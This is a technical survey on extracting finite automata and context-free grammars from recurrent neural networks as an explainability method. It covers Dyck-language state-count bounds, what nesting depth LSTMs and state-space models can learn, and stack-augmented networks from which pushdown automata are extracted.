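# Learning context-free grammars from recurrent neural networks as an explainability method

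## The task, and why a finite automaton is not enough for nested structure

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sequence one symbol at a time and, after each symbol, updates a fixed-size vector of numbers called its hidden state. RNNs have done well in machine translation, speech recognition and anomaly detection. They can also learn formal languages. For example, after training on enough correctly bracketed expressions, an RNN can distinguish most well-formed strings from ill-formed ones. How it does so is hard to see, because whatever rule it follows lies in the combined effect of its numerical weights. Grammar extraction tries to write that rule down in symbols. Researchers query the trained network with strings, or examine its hidden state as it reads, and use the results to build an automaton or a grammar that accepts the same strings. Grammar extraction is part of grammatical inference,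 the study of how to learn grammars from data. Most grammar extraction results concern small networks and artificial languages, for which the experimenters know the correct grammar in advance.

The task is to take a trained network and produce a grammar that a person can read. In *Synthesizing Context-free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Yellin and Weiss (2021) set out to extract a context-free grammar, which is a list of rewriting rules of the kind used to define the syntax of programming languages. They believed their method was the first to do this for an ordinary RNN. In any such experiment, the intended language, whose grammar generated the training strings, may differ from the learned language, which is the set of strings the trained network accepts.

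That gap is much of the reason for extracting anything. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, trained an LSTM, a common kind of RNN with gates that control what its memory keeps, to recognise simple email addresses. It classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly. In under two seconds, their extraction procedure found that the network also accepted 25.net, which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no errors in 400 seconds. Explanations of single predictions do little to characterise a model as a whole, according to da Silva and Yovine (2026) in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, whereas a grammar covers every string at once.

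Once a symbolic description exists, standard algorithms can check it. In *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces*, Okudono, Waga and colleagues (2019) point to reachability analysis and model checking, which decide whether a finite machine can enter a given state or break a given requirement. The description can also help to repair the network. In *Inducing Regular Grammars Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, Cohen, Caciularu and colleagues (2017) trained an RNN on a toy grammar of English word order and found from the extracted automaton that the network accepted "The the boy stands". Each faulty state of the automaton corresponds to a family of misclassified sentences, so they suggest generating new training data from those states. Yellin and Weiss suggest that the grammar could replace the network where it fails, since RNNs lose accuracy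 as structures nest more deeply.

The aims of understanding a network and correcting it can conflict. A grammar meant to explain a flawed network should reproduce its mistakes. A clean grammar extracted from that network may therefore explain it badly, but still help to correct it by showing what the network should have learned.

### How a network and an automaton read a string

A string is a finite sequence of symbols from a fixed alphabet, and a language is any set of strings. Two languages serve as the main examples here. The language aⁿbⁿ contains ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on, with one or more a's followed by the same number of b's. The Dyck language, named after the mathematician Walther von Dyck, is the set of correctly balanced bracket strings. Dyck-1 has one kind of bracket and contains (), (()) and the empty string, among others. Dyck-k has k kinds, and every closing bracket must match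 the most recent opening bracket that is still open, so ({}) belongs to Dyck-2 and ({)} does not. The nesting depth of a string is the largest number of brackets open at once, which is 1 for ()() and 3 for ((())).

An RNN begins with a fixed vector h₀. It converts the first symbol into a vector x₁, typically all zeros except for a 1 in the position that stands for that symbol, and combines the two into a new hidden state. The same function g then handles every later symbol:

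hₜ = g(hₜ₋₁, xₜ).

In the simplest design, the Elman network, g multiplies the old state and the new symbol by matrices of learned weights, adds a constant vector, and squashes each entry of the result into a fixed range. After the last symbol, a classifier f takes the final hidden state and returns accept or reject. For the string aabb, the network computes h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄, but f receives only h₄, so that vector must retain any information about the two a's that the decision depends on.

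Many of the networks in this field predict the next symbol instead of accepting or rejecting a string, so their predictions have to be converted into a yes or no. *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) uses a threshold for this. A string counts as accepted if the network assigned every symbol, including the end marker, at least some small probability ε at its position. Yellin and Weiss use the same rule. A threshold on the probability of the whole string would work badly because that probability is the product of the symbols' probabilities and shrinks with length, so long correct strings would be rejected just for being long.

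A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) reads a string the same way, but with a finite set of states instead of vectors. It has an alphabet Σ, a finite set Q of states, a start state q₀ in Q, a set F of accepting states, and a transition function δ that gives the next state for each pair of state and symbol. The DFA accepts a string if it is in a state in F after the last symbol. For Dyck-1 with a depth limit of 2, four states suffice: 0, 1 and 2 for the number of open brackets, and a reject state from which no symbol leads out. On (()), the DFA moves through 0, 1, 2, 1, 0 and accepts, because 0 is the accepting state. On (((, the third bracket sends it to the reject state. A language is regular if some DFA accepts exactly its strings.

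As Cohen and colleagues observe, the function g in an RNN plays the same role as δ in a DFA. In both machines, later behavior depends only on the current state and the symbols still to come, so if two strings lead to the same state, no continuation can distinguish them. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, a 2025 paper on how RNNs learn to track parity, uses this fact to extract an automaton directly from a network. Each hidden vector that occurs becomes a state, and running the network from that state on one more symbol gives a transition.

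### Finite automata as the starting point

Trained networks rarely revisit exactly the same vector, so most methods have to group similar vectors together. The classic method comes from Omlin and Giles in the 1990s, and *Formal Abstractions of Neural Sequence Models* (Weiss, 2021) illustrates it for a network with two hidden units. The method divides the range of each unit into q equal intervals, which splits the space of hidden states into cells, and treats each cell as one state of a DFA. Starting from the cell that contains h₀, it feeds in each symbol in turn and records which cell comes next, using the first vector that arrives in a cell to represent all of it. If two vectors in one cell behave differently, the grid was too coarse, and one tries again with a larger q.

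The grid can have too many cells. With 50 hidden units, even q = 2 gives 2⁵⁰. When Weiss and colleagues tried the method on their own networks, it did not complete a DFA within 1,000 seconds, and the unfinished DFAs often had over 60,000 states. Cohen and colleagues avoided the grid by clustering the vectors that actually occur. Weiss and colleagues instead adapted L*, an algorithm that learns a DFA from answers to queries about it. For networks trained on the seven Tomita languages, a standard set of small regular languages, they recovered each correct automaton in less than two seconds.

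Networks that output a number, such as the strength of a sentiment, call for a weighted finite automaton. This automaton has a vector α of initial weights, a matrix A_σ of real-valued transition weights for each symbol σ, and a vector β of final weights. The value of a string is the product of α, the matrices of its symbols in order, and β. Okudono and colleagues extracted such automata from RNNs and found that they ran about 1,300 times faster than the networks. Wei, Zhang and Sun (2022), in *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks for Natural Languages*, used an empirical rule to fill the gaps that sparse observed transitions leave in automata extracted from natural-language models. Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025), in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, extended extraction to alphabets with infinitely many symbols, such as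 the real numbers. Their automata for the Tomita networks had at most four states and agreed with the networks completely.

Extraction can work very well for regular languages. But the extracted automata have a finite number of states, and no finite number is enough to track arbitrarily deep nesting.

### Why no finite automaton accepts aⁿbⁿ

Suppose a DFA with N states accepts exactly the strings aⁿbⁿ. Each of the N + 1 strings a, aa, …, aᴺ⁺¹ leaves it in one of those N states, so at least two of them, say aⁱ and aʲ with i ≠ j, leave it in the same state.

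If we append i copies of b to both strings, the automaton ends in the same state for both, because it was in the same state before reading the b's. That final state must be accepting, because aⁱbⁱ is in the language. The automaton therefore also accepts aʲbⁱ, which is not in the language because it has unequal numbers of a's and b's. This contradicts the assumption, and since N could be any number, no DFA of any size can recognize the language.

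The same proof, with ( in place of a and ) in place of b, shows that no DFA accepts Dyck-1. It also rules out a DFA for Dyck-k, because Dyck-k contains strings that use only one of its k kinds of bracket.

A DFA has finitely many states, so it must reach the same state after two different numbers of a's. Some run of b's then completes a valid string for one number but not the other, and the DFA gives both the same answer. This proof does not apply to a finite part of the language. If n is at most 1,000, a DFA with 2,001 states plus a reject state classifies every string correctly: it has one state for each number of a's read, from 0 to 1,000, and one for each number of b's still to come once the b's have started, from 999 down to 0.

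### Grammars, derivation trees and stacks

A context-free grammar (CFG) describes a language by rewriting. It has terminal symbols, which are the letters of the final string, and nonterminal symbols, which are placeholders. One nonterminal is the start symbol. Each rule, or production, allows one to replace a single nonterminal by a given sequence of symbols, and the grammar is "context-free" because the replacement is allowed whatever stands to the left and right. For aⁿbⁿ two productions are enough:

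S → a S b
S → a b

Applying the first production twice and the second once turns S into aSb, then aaSbb, then aaabbb. Each step adds one a and one b, so their counts stay equal. Sennhauser and Berwick (2018) remark in *Evaluating the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Context-Free Grammars* that aⁿbⁿ may be considered the simplest context-free language.

A derivation tree records which production replaced which symbol. For aabb it looks like this:

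```
      S
    / | \
   a  S  b
     / \
    a   b
```

The parse tree pairs the outer a with the outer b and the inner a with the inner b. An automaton's run on the same string gives only a sequence of states, which does not show which a matches which b. This pairing is a good part of the explanation of a language's structure.

Yellin and Weiss note that a grammar for Dyck-2 needs only one nonterminal and four productions:

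D → ε
D → ( D )
D → { D }
D → D D

Here ε is the empty string. These rules generate only balanced strings, because the empty string is balanced, and putting a matching pair around a balanced string or writing two balanced strings side by side gives another balanced string. They also generate every balanced string, which follows by induction on length. The empty string comes from D → ε. Any other balanced string begins with an opening bracket that has a partner somewhere to the right, so it has the form (u)v or {u}v, where u and v are balanced and shorter than the whole string. If the grammar can generate all shorter balanced strings, it can generate this one by applying D → D D, replacing the left D with (D) or {D}, and then deriving u from the inner D and v from the right-hand D.

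Different grammars can generate the same language. The last production above gives ()()() several derivation trees, depending on which two pairs are grouped first. For two kinds of bracket, the version Hewitt and colleagues use amounts to D → (D)D, D → {D}D and D → ε. It has one fewer production and gives each string exactly one tree. An extraction method that returns either grammar describes the same set of strings, and neither grammar is evidence that the network builds the corresponding tree.

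A pushdown automaton is a finite automaton with a stack, a store of unlimited size in which only the top item is accessible. Pushdown automata accept exactly the context-free languages, although for some of these languages the machine must be allowed to choose between several possible moves. To check a Dyck-2 string, a pushdown automaton puts every opening bracket on the stack. At a closing bracket, it removes the top item if the two match and rejects the string if they do not or if the stack is empty. It accepts if the stack is empty when the string ends. Before Yellin and Weiss, researchers had extracted pushdown automata from RNNs only where the network came with an external stack.

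### The cost of approximating a grammar with states

A real network stores its hidden state in a fixed number of bits, so it is a finite machine and some DFA describes it exactly. The case for grammars therefore can't rest on the impossibility proof. It has to rest on a grammar being smaller and easier to read than the equivalent DFA.

Consider Dyck-k with the nesting depth limited to m. Hewitt and colleagues, who call this language Dyck-(k,m), give the DFA for it. It works by listing in advance every possible content of the stack in the pushdown automaton and making each one a separate state. There is one empty stack, k stacks with a single opening bracket, k² with two, and so on up to kᵐ with m. For k of at least 2 the total is

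1 + k + k² + … + kᵐ = (kᵐ⁺¹ − 1)/(k − 1),

and one more state serves to reject. (The paper's own figure of kᵐ⁺¹ − 1 agrees with this sum for two kinds of bracket but is too high for three or more.) With k = 2 and m = 10 the sum comes to 2,047.

No DFA can do this with fewer states. For any two different stacks, the sequence of closing brackets that exactly empties the first completes a balanced string after the first but not after the second, because either some bracket fails to match or the number of brackets differs. By the argument used for aⁿbⁿ, a DFA that merged the two states would therefore make a mistake. The reject state must also stay separate, since every stack within the limit can still be closed to complete a balanced string.

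| Depth limit m | One kind of bracket | Two kinds | Three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 13 |
| 5 | 6 | 63 | 364 |
| 10 | 11 | 2,047 | 88,573 |
| Productions in the grammar, at any depth | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The state counts in the table exclude the reject state. With one kind of bracket, the automaton only has to count, and each extra level of depth adds one state. With two kinds, it also has to track the order of the open brackets, and each extra level roughly doubles the number of states. The grammar needs one more production for each new kind of bracket and none for extra depth.

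Extraction experiments show the same limit. Weiss and colleagues trained two networks on balanced parentheses mixed with letters, with examples up to depth 11, and applied their DFA method for up to 400 seconds. Every automaton the method proposed was correct up to some depth, and each counterexample from the network raised that depth by one. The best automata reached depth 8 and agreed with their networks on 99.98% of the training strings, which is a success by the usual measure. But a reader who had only the last automaton would have to notice that its states form a repeating pattern and guess that the pattern continues. Okudono and colleagues found the same limit with weighted automata, which approximated an RNN for a weighted version of balanced parentheses only up to a certain depth.

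A finite automaton can also be hard to understand. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2026) notes that automata can be very complex and hard to interpret directly, and develops a method that explains a single decision by the smallest set of input characters responsible for it. Such a method seems suited to a DFA with 2,047 states, but a grammar with four productions is short enough to understand without it.

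The four-production grammar is short, but it accepts balanced strings of depth 50 or 5,000 whether or not the network does, whereas a DFA with a depth limit accepts none beyond that limit. Yellin and Weiss openly accept this, and want a grammar that both explains the finite language the RNN has learned and extends it to unlimited depth. The grammar is therefore partly a hypothesis about the language the network was approaching.

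### Why bracket languages are the standard test

Almost every experiment in this field uses Dyck languages or close relatives of them. The justification is a theorem that Chomsky and Schützenberger (1959), in *The Algebraic theory of context-free languages*, published in the early years of formal language theory, and for which Roos (2025), in *Chomsky-Schützenberger Representation Theorem*, has since supplied a computer-checked proof. It says that for every context-free language L there are a Dyck language D, a regular language R and a relabelling h such that

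L = h(D ∩ R).

To build L, we start with all balanced strings over enough kinds of bracket, keep only those that some finite automaton accepts, and replace each bracket with a fixed, possibly empty, piece of text. For example, to build aⁿbⁿ, let D be Dyck-1 and let R contain the strings of one or more opening brackets followed by one or more closing brackets. The strings in both sets are (), (()), ((())) and so on, and replacing ( with a and ) with b gives aⁿbⁿ. The filtering and replacement need only finitely many states, so all the unbounded nesting in L comes from the balanced brackets.

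The number of bracket kinds depends on L, but two kinds can encode any number. The i-th opening bracket becomes a ( followed by i copies of {, and its partner becomes i copies of } followed by a ). Any mismatch between the original brackets then produces a mismatch in the encoding. Sennhauser and Berwick rely on this to argue that Dyck-2 essentially covers all context-free languages, and that showing that an LSTM can learn Dyck-2 would be a first step towards showing that the entire class is learnable.

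The theorem is often cited for more than it shows, since it concerns which strings belong to which language and not what a network will learn from examples. The coding trick also increases nesting depth, because it turns a bracket of kind i into i + 1 nested ones, and deep nesting is hard for networks. Success on Dyck-2 up to depth 10 therefore does not guarantee success on a language with many kinds of bracket, let alone one with a complicated filter R. Failure on Dyck-2 is easier to interpret, because few context-free languages that depend on the order of nested items are simpler. Dyck-1 is a weaker test, because a network can pass it by counting open brackets without tracking their order.

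## What nested structure a recurrent network can have learned

The amount of nesting a grammar can recover from a network depends on how many open brackets the network's state can record and how many the network has learned to record in training. Proofs have largely settled how many the state can record, but finding out how many a network learns to record takes experiments, and the early ones gave conflicting results.

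### Unlimited and fixed precision

Siegelmann and Sontag proved in 1992 that RNNs are Turing-complete, which means they can carry out any computation that a computer program can. The proof assumes numbers of infinite precision and unlimited computing time. With infinitely many digits, a single number can hold a whole stack. For example, let the digit 1 stand for ( and 2 for {, and write the open brackets after a decimal point, newest first. After ({{ the number is 0.221. To push another (, the network divides by ten and adds 0.1, which gives 0.1221. To pop it, the network multiplies by ten and drops the digit before the point. *On the Practical Ability of Recurrent Neural Networks to Recognize Hierarchical Languages* (Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal, 2020) uses a similar encoding to build an RNN that simulates any deterministic pushdown automaton, meaning one that never has to choose between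 moves. Each extra level of nesting takes more digits, so with a fixed number of digits the oldest brackets are eventually lost.

Real networks have a fixed number of digits. If a network has d hidden units and stores each in p bits, its state can take at most 2^(dp) values. Like a DFA for Dyck-k, the network has to keep all kᵐ possible stacks of m open brackets apart. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that 2^(dp) must be at least kᵐ, or equivalently

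m ≤ dp / log₂ k.

This limit holds regardless of how the network updates its state. With 50 hidden units of 32 bits each, the state cannot track Dyck-2 beyond depth 1,600.

For k = 1 the formula sets no limit, because log₂ 1 is 0. The network only needs to count, and b bits can store a count as high as 2ᵇ − 1. Some theorists assume away this limit. In *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024) let the whole-number part of each unit grow without limit and fix only the number of bits after the point. A network can then count indefinitely and so handle Dyck-1 at any depth. Counting is not enough for Dyck-2, which has two kinds of bracket. According to *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021), the number of configurations a counter machine can reach grows only polynomially with input length, while Dyck-2 needs exponentially many.

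### A stack in twenty hidden units

The formula gives a ceiling, and a network might need far more memory than it implies. Hewitt and colleagues proved that it need not, by choosing the weights of a network by hand. Their LSTM generates Dyck-k up to depth m with

3m⌈log₂ k⌉ − m

hidden units, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For k = 2 and m = 10 this is 20 units, against the DFA's 2,047 states.

An LSTM has a memory vector, the cell state, and gates that multiply its entries by numbers between 0 and 1. The construction divides the cell state into m slots and keeps the oldest open bracket in slot 1. At an opening bracket, the input gate is 1 only at the first empty slot, so the network writes the bracket there and leaves the others unchanged. At a closing bracket, the forget gate is 0 at the last filled slot, which erases it. The output gate passes only the last filled slot to the hidden state,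 from which the network predicts the next symbol. This requires gates of exactly 0 or 1, which the usual gate function approaches but never reaches. With limited precision, however, its output rounds to exactly 0 or 1 for large negative or positive inputs.

The number of units depends on how a slot encodes its bracket. Giving each kind of bracket its own unit takes k units per slot. Binary codes are shorter, but the output layer computes a weighted sum, and a sum weighted to detect 01 gives 11 the same score. The construction avoids this by storing each code followed by its opposite bits, so that 01 becomes 0110 and 11 becomes 1100. The right code then scores at least one point more than any other. Another ⌈log₂ k⌉ − 1 constant units shift the scores to 1 for a match and 0 or less for a mismatch. The total is 3⌈log₂ k⌉ − 1 units per slot, or two when k = 2.

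An Elman network has no gates, so it needs twice as many units, or 40 for the same example. It keeps two copies of the stack, shifts one as if for a push and the other as if for a pop, and uses the incoming symbol to suppress the wrong one. The paper gives constructions for only these two architectures, though the lower bound applies to any recurrent network with fixed precision. For a vocabulary of 100,000 symbols and depth 3, the LSTM needs 150 units, whereas the standard construction for building a DFA into a network would need about 10²⁰.

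An ordinary LSTM therefore has room for substantial nesting. The proof does not show that training ever finds such weights.

### Four experiments and the tasks behind them

Between 2018 and 2019, four groups trained recurrent networks on bracket strings and came to different conclusions. Skachkova, Trost and colleagues reached the most favourable one in *Closing Brackets with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018). They trained Elman networks, LSTMs and gated recurrent units (GRUs, a simpler relative of the LSTM) on 131,072 balanced strings, then tested whether the networks could supply the last closing bracket of 10,000 new strings. On the harder of their two datasets, the LSTM was right 99.96% of the time with two kinds of bracket and 99.98% with four. It stayed almost perfect on strings of well over 100 symbols, while the GRU did well up to about 20.

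Bernardy (2018), in *Can Recurrent Neural Networks Learn Nested Recursion?*, reported mixed results. He used five kinds of bracket and 102,400 ten-symbol training strings, so the networks never saw nesting deeper than five levels in training. The test strings had five extra opening brackets in front and the matching closing brackets at the end. He scored only the closing brackets, where guessing gives 20% accuracy. An LSTM with 40 units fell to about 60% on the closing brackets that depended on unseen depths. This figure may overstate the network's ability, since he kept the version of each network that did best on the test data. A special-purpose unit with a built-in stack made no errors.

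Sennhauser and Berwick reached the most negative conclusion, that their LSTM had learned a statistical approximation and not the rules. They generated a million Dyck-2 strings of 100 symbols, used half for training and half for testing, and had the LSTM predict the kind of a closing bracket from everything before it. With 50 hidden units, the error rate was only 0.38%. They then trained networks on only some *distances* (the number of symbols between a closing bracket and its partner) or *embedded depths* (the deepest nesting between the two). A network with 10 hidden units trained only on distances 2, 6, 10 and so on made 5.4 times as many errors on the distances in between. When trained only on odd embedded depths, it made 5.9 times as many errors on the even ones. It did much worse on depths and distances beyond the training range. The ratios are good evidence of a generalization gap,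 but a large ratio can still mean few errors when the starting error is small.

Differences between the tasks explain much of the disagreement. In *Learning the Dyck Language with Attention-based Seq2Seq Models*, Yu, Vu and Kuhn (2019) point out that a network can find the last bracket of a balanced string without tracking nesting. It only needs to count open brackets and store the most recent bracket that it opened when the count was zero. In {()}({}), for example, the count returns to zero after the fourth symbol. The next bracket is (, so the string must end in ), whatever lies between. A network could therefore score 100% on the task of Skachkova and colleagues without tracking the brackets inside. Bernardy saw signs of this shortcut in his results. The LSTM's accuracy was close to 90% at the end of the string, where the matching opening bracket is farthest away, and lowest in the middle.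 He suggests that it had learned to count and to remember the first symbol.

Predicting a closing bracket is harder to do without learning the nesting, but it tests only the top of the stack. Yu and colleagues therefore also tested whether networks could close every open bracket in the right order. They used a million Dyck-2 prefixes of up to 100 symbols and an LSTM that reads each prefix in both directions. On strings like those in training, their basic model got the first closing bracket right 96.3% of the time but the whole sequence only 82.1%. A version with attention, which gives the network access to each input symbol instead of one fixed-size vector, raised these figures to 99.9% and 97.8%. On strings up to three times deeper than the training strings, that version still predicted the first bracket well, but its accuracy on whole sequences fell sharply. One such network, trained to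 depth 10 and tested at depth 20, closed the first nine brackets correctly, then jumped to the start of the string and stopped too early.

### Depth limits these networks more than length

Longer random strings tend to nest more deeply, so a test on longer strings can mix up the effects of length and depth. Bhattamishra and colleagues separated the two by training LSTMs on 10,000 strings of 2 to 50 symbols, once with no limit on depth and once with a limit of 10. At each position the network had to predict every symbol that could legally come next, and a string counted as correct only if every prediction was right. The figures are averages over the five best training configurations.

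| Language | Length 2–50, any depth | Length 52–100, any depth | Length 52–100, depth at most 10 | Length 102–150, depth at most 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-2 | 99.5% | 75.1% | 99.6% | 96.0% |
| Dyck-3 | 97.3% | 54.0% | 96.3% | 89.5% |
| Dyck-4 | 97.8% | 50.7% | 95.1% | 87.0% |

When nesting depth is limited, most of the drop in accuracy on longer strings disappears. In a separate experiment, networks trained on strings up to depth 15 became gradually less accurate on deeper strings of the same lengths as depth increased.

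Hewitt and colleagues got even better results at small depths. They gave LSTMs exactly the number of units in their formula and trained them on up to 20 million symbols, with depth limits of 3 and 5 and up to 128 kinds of bracket. On strings up to twice as long as any in training, the error in closing brackets was below one in 10,000. With 128 kinds of bracket, the training data covered only about 0.03% of the possible stacks, and 69% of the stacks in the test data were new. Those LSTMs therefore cannot have memorised the states of a DFA one by one, and had learned something that carries over between stacks, at least within the depth limit.

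A shortage of memory does not explain the failures at greater depth. Sennhauser and Berwick calculated that their task needs at most 50 bits of storage, and their largest LSTM had 11,200 trainable parameters. Yet the number of hidden units their networks needed to stay within 5% error grew exponentially with embedded depth, whereas the hand-built LSTM grows only in proportion to depth. Bernardy increased his networks from 40 to 160 units and saw little improvement. The training method also matters. Mali, Ororbia and colleagues compared training algorithms and got stable results on several Dyck languages from one combination of algorithm and modified LSTM, but they found that RNNs without external memory could not recognise Dyck-2.

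### Newer recurrent designs

State-space models are recurrent networks with a simpler update, which makes them faster to train:

hₜ = A(xₜ) ∘ hₜ₋₁ + B(xₜ),

where ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Sarrof and colleagues proved that two layers of this kind can handle Dyck-k up to a fixed depth, with about as little memory as the hand-built LSTM. The mechanism is different, though. The first layer counts the current depth, and the second remembers the latest bracket opened at each depth. To close a bracket, the network looks up the entry for the current depth, so it needs no stack. Two networks can therefore accept the same strings in different ways, and a grammar inferred from their answers alone could not tell them apart.

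They also trained Mamba, a state-space model, on eight kinds of bracket with depth up to 10. After training on strings of up to 700 symbols, two-layer models were almost perfect on strings of 700 to 1,400. Mamba did less well on languages that need unlimited counting, including Dyck-1, which has only one kind of bracket but no depth limit. It learned these languages on strings of up to 50 symbols but was less accurate on strings of 51 to 100, probably because longer strings push the count to values that never occurred in training.

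*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) extends the theory to Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design whose state is a matrix. Even a restricted version can recognise every star-free language, including Dyck-k with a depth limit. Star-free languages are the regular languages that don't require counting in cycles, such as telling whether a count is odd or even. When trained on star-free tasks about changing variables, models with recurrent layers generalised fully to much longer sequences.

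These results make the pessimism of 2018 less justified for nesting of limited depth, but they do not show that recurrent networks can learn nesting of unlimited depth. Recent tests also tend to increase string length more than nesting depth. For instance, *Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization* (2026) trains on strings of at most 40 symbols and tests on strings of up to 2,560, with a maximum depth of 5 in both.

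### A check to run before extracting a grammar

Average accuracy is a poor measure of how well a network handles nesting, because most brackets in random strings have a partner close by. In the tests by Skachkova and colleagues, even the harder strings averaged only eight symbols. Models with similar averages can also have different weaknesses. Two of the models that Yu and colleagues trained scored 96.4% and 96.3%, but one failed mainly as the number of open brackets rose and the other as the distance to the partner grew.

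The first check should therefore be accuracy at each depth and each distance, measured separately on strings with at least two kinds of bracket. The last bracket of ({{({()} has two symbols between it and its partner and closes with five brackets open, while the last bracket of ({}{}{}{}{}) has ten symbols in between and only one bracket open. The test should leave out closing brackets that come straight after their partners, since the network can predict those from the previous symbol alone. It should also record the greatest depth reached earlier in the string, because Yu and colleagues found that most of their models made more errors, even at shallow positions, after a string had gone deeper than the training data.

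If the network predicts symbols, one can compare the probability of the correct closing bracket with the total for all closing brackets, as Hewitt and colleagues did. If it only accepts or rejects strings, the test needs incorrect strings, and *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) notes that it is hard to choose ones that rule out shortcuts. Random strings are too easy to reject, because most have the wrong number of brackets. Swapping two neighbouring closing brackets of different kinds, which turns ({}) into ({)}, breaks the nesting but leaves every count unchanged.

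During extraction, the network's answers are less reliable beyond the depth at which its accuracy drops. An algorithm that learns from answers beyond that depth may turn the network's errors into rules. Yellin and Weiss designed their method to infer a grammar from examples with fairly small depths and short distances.

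## Reading a counter or a stack from the network's internal state

The most direct way to recover a grammar from a network is to find the memory in which it tracks nesting and work out the rules for updating that memory. This is easiest when the researchers built the memory themselves. In *Higher Order Recurrent Networks and Grammatical Inference*, Giles, Sun and colleagues (1989) connected a small recurrent network to an external stack, so the network only had to learn how to use the stack. *The Neural Network Pushdown Automaton* (Sun, Giles and colleagues, 1993) describes this design (NNPDA) in full and explains how to extract an ordinary pushdown automaton from it.

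### A stack that gradient descent can train

The network acts as the stack's controller. At each step it receives its own previous state, the next input symbol and a reading of the top of the stack. From these it computes a new state and a number A between −1 and 1, which operates the stack. The rules of a pushdown automaton depend on the combination of all three inputs, so the controller multiplies them together:

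Sᵢ(t+1) = g( Σ Wᵢⱼₖₗ Sⱼ(t) Rₖ(t) Iₗ(t) + θᵢ ).

Here S is the state, R the stack reading, I the input symbol, W the weights and θ a constant, and g squashes the result into the range 0 to 1. If only one unit in each vector is on, each weight corresponds to one rule for moving from state j to state i when symbol k is on top of the stack and symbol l is the input. This network is third-order because it multiplies three vectors, while second-order networks multiply only two.

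Gradient descent changes each weight slightly to reduce the error, so it needs a stack whose contents also change slightly, whereas an ordinary push either happens or does not. Sun and colleagues solved this by giving each symbol on the stack a length between 0 and 1. The network outputs a number A that controls the stack. A positive value pushes the current input symbol with length A, a negative value removes a length of |A| from the top, and a value close to zero does nothing.

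Das, Giles and Sun (1992), in *Learning Context-free Grammars*, give an example in which the stack holds, from the top down, 0.4 of a, 0.5 of b and 0.8 of c. If the next input is c and A is 0.6, then 0.6 of c goes on top. If A is −0.9 at the next step, all of the new c and 0.3 of the a come off, which leaves 0.1 of a, 0.5 of b and 0.8 of c. The controller always reads the top 1.0 of the stack, which here is 0.1 of a, 0.5 of b and 0.4 of c. If it read only the topmost symbol, the reading would jump whenever a tiny amount of a symbol appeared or vanished. During training, A should approach −1, 0 or 1, so that the stack behaves increasingly like an ordinary one.

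Sun and colleagues train the network on strings labelled only as legal or illegal. They score each string by H = S − L, where S is the final value of one chosen state unit and L is the total length left on the stack. Training moves H towards 1 for legal strings, which requires an empty stack, and to 0 or below for illegal ones.

### From the trained network to a pushdown automaton

The extraction has four steps:

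1. Round the stack actions. A value of A above 0.5 becomes a push, one below −0.5 a pop, and anything in between no action.
2. Cluster the states. The researchers run the network on all the strings it classifies correctly, collect the state vectors and group them with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each vector to the nearest of k centres. Each cluster becomes one state. If the units are already close to 0 or 1, rounding each unit is enough.
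3. Record the transitions. Starting from the initial state and an empty stack, they feed in every possible symbol and note the next state, the stack action and the new stack reading. They repeat this for each new combination of state and reading until no more appear.
4. Minimise. No general algorithm finds the smallest pushdown automaton for a language. But if each combination of input, stack reading and action counts as a single symbol, the machine becomes a finite automaton, and standard minimisation applies.

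A textbook construction can then convert the pushdown automaton into a context-free grammar, though often a bulky one.

For balanced parentheses, Sun and colleagues trained the network on 50 strings of at most eight symbols. It correctly classified every string of up to 20 symbols, but small errors in the stack lengths built up on longer ones. Rounding removed those errors. The extracted automaton correctly classified every random string of 50 to 100 symbols that the network had misclassified. For 1ⁿ0ⁿ, which is aⁿbⁿ in other letters, the extracted automaton had six states, which minimisation reduced to four.

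Both languages need the stack only as a counter. The third language, palindromes with a marked centre such as abcba, also depends on the order of the stored symbols. Second- and third-order networks could not learn it, even with hints marking the point after which no continuation could make a string legal. The researchers succeeded by adding a separate action weight for every on-off combination of the state units. This network made four mistakes on 29,523 strings, and its rounded version made none on 21,523,359.

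The palindrome automaton has seven states, although three are enough: one for the first half, one for the second and a trap state for strings that can no longer be accepted. Some of its states occur in both halves. State 2, for example, occurs after a b in the first half, when b is on top of the stack, and just after the centre marker when a is on top. The machine can therefore tell the halves apart by comparing its state with the top of the stack. A method that used only the network's outputs could not have revealed this.

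The automaton in the diagram is correct for palindromes, but it does not entirely match the network. It gives the trap state no exit because the researchers knew that no further input could make a string legal once it reached that state. The network's own trap states had exits, and the illegal string bbcbabacabab ended in an ordinary state.

Das and colleagues compared networks with and without hints on four languages. Without hints, no network learned aⁿbⁿcbᵐaᵐ or aⁿ⁺ᵐbⁿcᵐ. With hints, the third-order network made no errors on three of the languages and had an error rate of 3.98% on aⁿbⁿcbᵐaᵐ. A low error rate can make a network look better than it is. On aⁿbⁿ without hints, the third-order network misclassified 1.03% of 65,534 strings, or about 675. Only seven of the 65,534 strings belong to the language, so a network that rejected every string would have made only seven errors.

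### Counting in an LSTM cell

Most RNNs have no external stack, but an LSTM can develop a counter. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, explain how from the update of its cell state c:

cₜ = fₜ ∘ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ∘ c̃ₜ.

The forget gate f and the input gate i lie between 0 and 1, and the proposed change c̃ lies between −1 and 1. If both gates are 1 and c̃ is +1 for every a and −1 for every b, one entry of the cell state c takes the values 1, 2, 1, 0 on the string aabb. Setting i to 0 and f to 1 keeps the count, and setting both to 0 resets it. These values are all at the ends of their ranges, where large inputs keep them steady, so training can find and maintain them fairly easily.

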